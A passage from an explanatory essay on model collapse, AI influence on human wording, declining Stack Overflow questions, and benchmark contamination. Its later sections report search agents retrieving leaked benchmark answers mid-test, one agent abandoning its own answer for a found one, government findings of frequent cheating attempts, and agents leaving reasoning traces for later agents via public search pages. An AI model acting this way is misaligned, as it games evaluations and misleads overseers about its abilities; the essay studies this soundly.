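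The August 2026 review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. The leading models improved rapidly while model-written text was spreading, so they haven't undergone late collapse. Early collapse would be harder to notice, because few benchmarks cover the rare facts and expressions that would disappear first.

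### How models affect speech and writing

People also learn from model-written text. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched speech for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They chose speech because people can't paste a chatbot's sentences into an unscripted conversation. They collected 1.4 million podcast episodes and used classifiers to select about 825,000 with spontaneous talk. They estimated how often people would have said a word without ChatGPT from a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

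In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, although the evidence was clear for only 13 of them.

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. This shows that one short session can change the words people choose, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts. People also pick up words from one another this way.

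The rise of "delve" didn't last. By the end of the study it was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts, and 35% less common in a general sample. The decline began around the time OpenAI gave free users a newer model and the public learned to see "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a mixed pattern in unscripted podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, but only five of the increases and two of the declines were statistically significant.

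A loss of variety in ideas would matter more than the spread of a few fashionable words. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of the writers get ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better, but those stories were more similar to one another.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a possible cycle in which uniform training text leads to uniform outputs, which then change what people expect and write. It concludes that the documented harms outweigh the evidence that models promote diversity. The decline of "delve" suggests that people can resist a habit they have noticed, but a familiar plot or line of argument is harder to notice than a word.

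### Fewer easy questions on Stack Overflow

Chatbots also reduce what people add to shared knowledge. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions that anyone can read, answer or correct. If a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the answer stays private. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese and with two mathematics sites. It estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by about 16% by June 2023. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate of a 25% reduction within six months and research showing that most of the decline was among newer users.

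The remaining questions are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python from 2020 to 2025. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The share of questions about rare topics also rose relative to common ones, which chatbots had more text to learn from.

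This partly contradicts the fear that chatbots will empty such sites, but a larger share of advanced questions doesn't necessarily mean more of them. If the site now gets less than 28% as many Python questions as before, the number of advanced ones has fallen too (0.15/0.54 ≈ 0.28). Losing easy questions does little harm where the archive already has good answers. It could do more harm for new software, because the first users may ask a chatbot that had no earlier answers to train on.

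### Reworded test questions in training data

Published text can also bring reworded test questions into training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for items that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. Developers' standard filters mostly look for matching strings of text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

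They measured the effect with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles based on short stories. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, then repeated the training with 500 of those replaced by reworded versions of half the MuSR puzzles. The second version of each model scored 10 to 11 points higher than the first on the other half of the puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the first version got worse during training.

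The result weakens the case for relying on held-out questions. Keeping half of a benchmark secret prevents models from memorizing it, but their scores on the secret half can still rise if they practice on rewordings of the public half. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a different test of the same ability. If only the original score has risen, the model has probably learned that type of question. Their MuSR results are hard to interpret this way because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the second test. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised scores on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, so some of this practice improved a wider skill. The researchers conclude that contamination makes benchmark gains hard to interpret, not that the gains are illusory.

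Synthetic training text may make contamination worse, since developers now produce enormous numbers of rewordings. Niklaus and colleagues report slightly less contamination in their rewritten pages than in the originals, but they searched for matching strings of words, a method that misses most rewordings.

### Answers that models find during a test

An agent with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked the web pages that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved while taking Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the question and its answer in a dataset on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer and then discarded it for the one it had found. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell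 by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this drop changes the overall score by half a point at most.

Medical exam questions are much easier to find online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from one medical test. The leaks can't have added much to its score, because Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it. They also report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent they tested had found the explicit answer to only three of those questions, which could add two points at most. The rest of the difference may come from comparing easier questions with harder ones.

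Agents can also leave traces for one another. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a LessWrong post about a finding by Anthropic, explains that some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. When an agent searches such a site during a test, the query puts part of its reasoning online, where the next agent to take the test may find it.

The effect on scores has been small so far. Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, reported in 2025 that successful cheating appeared relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although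 attempts were much more common.

### Blocked sources and fresh questions

Blocking known sources is easy, but anyone can post another copy elsewhere. Limiting agents to trusted sources doesn't always prevent leaks either. Valyu's research agent, which seems to search restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the leaked answers in the test on which Gemini found 60. But on another test, with questions drawn from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents and publishing full search logs, so that outsiders can check how an agent reached its answer.

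Questions about recent facts avoid both old training data and old web pages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on little-known facts published within the 90 days before the test was built. Models with search scored 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, and their rankings on BrowseComp did not reliably predict their rankings on the new test. People needed about as much effort on both tests, so the new questions probably aren't much harder in themselves. Memory probably explains the gap. Without web access, models answered up to 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions when they had four attempts at each, but fewer than 2% of the new ones.

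If a model already knows an answer, its score is weak evidence of how well it can search, even though the model isn't cheating. Fresh questions also go out of date. Once the next models have trained on those 90 days of news, researchers have to write new questions and show that they are as hard as the old ones before comparing results from different years.

### What this means for the four views

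The cultural-technology account holds that models condense human knowledge. A model trained partly on model-written text gets some of that knowledge through earlier models, along with whatever they added or got wrong. Farrell and colleagues could reply that traditions have always worked like this, since singers learn songs from other singers who changed them. Computer-checked synthetic solutions are harder to reconcile with this account, because they may contain correct steps that nobody has written. As developers use more of this text, it becomes less accurate to call a model a summary of human writing.

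Chen and colleagues rely on expert-level results, so their argument depends on how much of those results contamination could explain. The measured effects are usually a few points for leaked answers and about ten for reworded questions. Effects of that size could reverse a ranking, but they couldn't explain a rise from 13% to 98% on unpublished mathematics problems in about a year.

Contamination is a bigger problem for researchers who score each ability separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The web has far more versions of beginners' programming exercises than of most spatial puzzles, so a model's profile may partly reflect which kinds of test people post online. People who share Chollet's view can cite the MuSR experiment as a case of developers using practice to produce a particular skill, though the improvement on a second programming test shows that practice sometimes improves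 more than the skill it targets.

Independent evidence of new abilities is also harder to get when models learn from one another. If ten companies train on text from the same older model, their models may share its strengths and mistakes, so ten similar results are weaker evidence than they seem. Studies that look for a general factor have the same problem because they treat each model as a separate test-taker.

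Checks for contamination now also depend on models. Wang and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to look for leaked answers, and on one test it missed about one in six of the leaks that people identified.
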